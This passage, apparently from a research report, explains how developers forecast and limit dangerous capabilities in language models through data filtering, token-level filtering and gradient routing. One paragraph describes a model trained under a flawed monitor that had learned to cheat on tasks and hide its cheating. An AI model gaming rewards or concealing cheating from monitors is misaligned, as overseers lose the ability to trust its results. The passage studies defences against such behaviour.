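Repeated runs take much more compute, but without them nobody can tell how much a forecast depends on the random seed. Developers could reduce the compute needed by branching, which means starting several short runs from one checkpoint with the data in different orders. Ten branches that each cover the last 5% of training would take half as much compute as a full run. They would show how much chance affects the end of training, but not how much it affected the model before the checkpoint.

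Outside researchers need access because a company has an interest in reporting that its alarms work. Non-profit developers provided nearly everything such researchers could want for Olmo 3 and the Pythia family, but these models are far smaller than frontier models. For the largest commercial models, outsiders usually get the finished model at most, and they can't determine from it what data it was trained on. In a study cited by Biderman and colleagues, methods for telling whether a model had trained on a given text did barely better than guessing on the Pythia models.

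Companies also disclose little about the safety measures they use during training. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, noted that several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful material from their data, but that none had said precisely what they removed, how much, by what method or how they judged the result. OpenAI's gpt-oss models are much harder to fine-tune for harmful purposes than comparable open models, but according to Barez and colleagues, the company has not fully disclosed how it achieved this.

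The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Most of them must also document the training process and give the documentation to the EU's AI Office on request. A regulator could learn the training plan from this documentation, which is enough for some conditional forecasts. The Act does not require developers to release checkpoints or to record forecasts before a training run.

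### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Developers can also shape training so that there is less to forecast. If they leave out the text from which a model would learn a dangerous subject, they don't have to predict when it will master that subject.

O'Brien and colleagues tested this on models with 6.9 billion weights, trained on 550 billion tokens. They wanted the models to lack knowledge related to biological threats, and they tested for that knowledge with relatively harmless questions. A language model extracted key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. The filter kept any training document with fewer than two of these terms, which was about 92% of the main dataset. The stricter version discarded the rest, while a milder version used a small classifier in the last stage of training to keep the harmless documents among them. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed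 for training.

When the filtered models had to judge each possible answer separately, they did about as badly as guessing. Their performance on unrelated subjects did not measurably decline. A few hundred steps of fine-tuning are usually enough for attackers to undo safeguards added after training, but the filtered models still resisted learning the missing material after 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of relevant text. This durability is the most valuable result for forecasting, because a prediction that the model will lack certain knowledge stays true through a good deal of further training.

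But the models could still use the missing information if it was in the prompt, and none of the defences the team tested withstood fine-tuning combined with such prompts. Filtering also seems to work for knowledge but not for tendencies such as toxicity. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this is because precise facts come from a small part of the data, while toxicity doesn't depend on precise facts. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) makes a similar distinction and adds that filtering has failed for some narrow scientific topics. It also leaves open whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need stricter filters, and whether a model could work out a dangerous ability from harmless data. So a developer who filters still needs to make a forecast, though a narrower one.

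Moonshot tried this by removing cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Reuters' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) places in the 3-trillion-parameter class. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still well above the previous model's 33%. The modest effect is not surprising, because hacking draws on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep.

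Finer filters may work better. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French from phrases scattered through English documents, so removing only documents that are mainly about a subject can leave a lot behind. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) removed individual tokens instead, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. On medical text, its largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the computing power. For a model trained with whole documents removed, the figure was about one 30th. Both methods had a stronger effect on larger models.

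Rathi and Radford put interpretability to practical use. They used sparse autoencoders to label which tokens were medical, then trained low-compute classifiers on those labels. The features only had to be good enough to sort text, which is much easier than predicting how a network will develop.

### Confining knowledge to one part of the network

Filtering fails when the labels are wrong, since the model learns from every dangerous document that gets through. Gradient routing, which Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced, lets the model learn the subject but controls where it stores what it learns. Normally every example adjusts all the weights. With gradient routing, each update to a weight *w* includes a multiplier *m* that depends on the example:

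*w* ← *w* − η*m* · (slope of the loss with respect to *w*)

Here η is the learning rate. For a document about a dangerous subject, *m* is 1 in a small reserved part of the network and 0 everywhere else. After training, the developer deletes the reserved part.

The method can work even when many labels are missing. In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues confined what a model learned from predicting the word "California" to a single number in its list of activations. Words such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento" became associated with the same number, although the researchers had routed only "California". They call this effect absorption. Once part of a network specialises in a subject, unlabelled examples of that subject tend to change the same part.

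In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) measured how much information leaks out of the part of a model reserved for it. They trained a small model on stories in English and Spanish, reserved part of the network for Spanish, and left a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved part, the model knew as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, although it had seen 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. By that measure, less than 1% of the information had leaked into the rest of the network, and larger models leaked less.

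They then removed biology from a 254-million-weight model trained on Wikipedia. Restoring the lost knowledge took 92 million tokens of biology text, as much as for a model trained with strict filtering. It took 13 million tokens for a model that had learned biology normally and then gone through a standard unlearning method. Their method needed about 5% more computing power to reach the same general ability.

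Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, gave a model separate removable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. A developer could then offer the full model to trusted users and a reduced one to everyone else, all from a single training run. In models with up to 5 billion weights, removing a module had nearly the same effect as filtering that subject out of the training data. When half the labels were missing, removing a module worked better than filtering but still left the model as capable on the removed subjects as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, compared with 85% for filtering.

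Routing may also work for tendencies, where filtering has done poorly. Ward and colleagues used their flawed monitor to decide which weights to update and left the reward alone, so the model gained nothing by hiding its cheating. After they deleted the reserved part, cheating of every kind fell almost to zero, and the model solved about 16 percentage points more problems than before training. They also trained it on related tasks where cheating was impossible, and developers may not always be able to construct such tasks.

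All these methods require someone to name the hazard in advance, so they can't replace warnings about unexpected abilities. They also work less well when dangerous and useful knowledge overlap. Roland and colleagues add that nobody yet knows whether fine-tuning and reinforcement learning would preserve or erode the separation between modules. A developer who relied on that separation would also have to forecast whether it would last.
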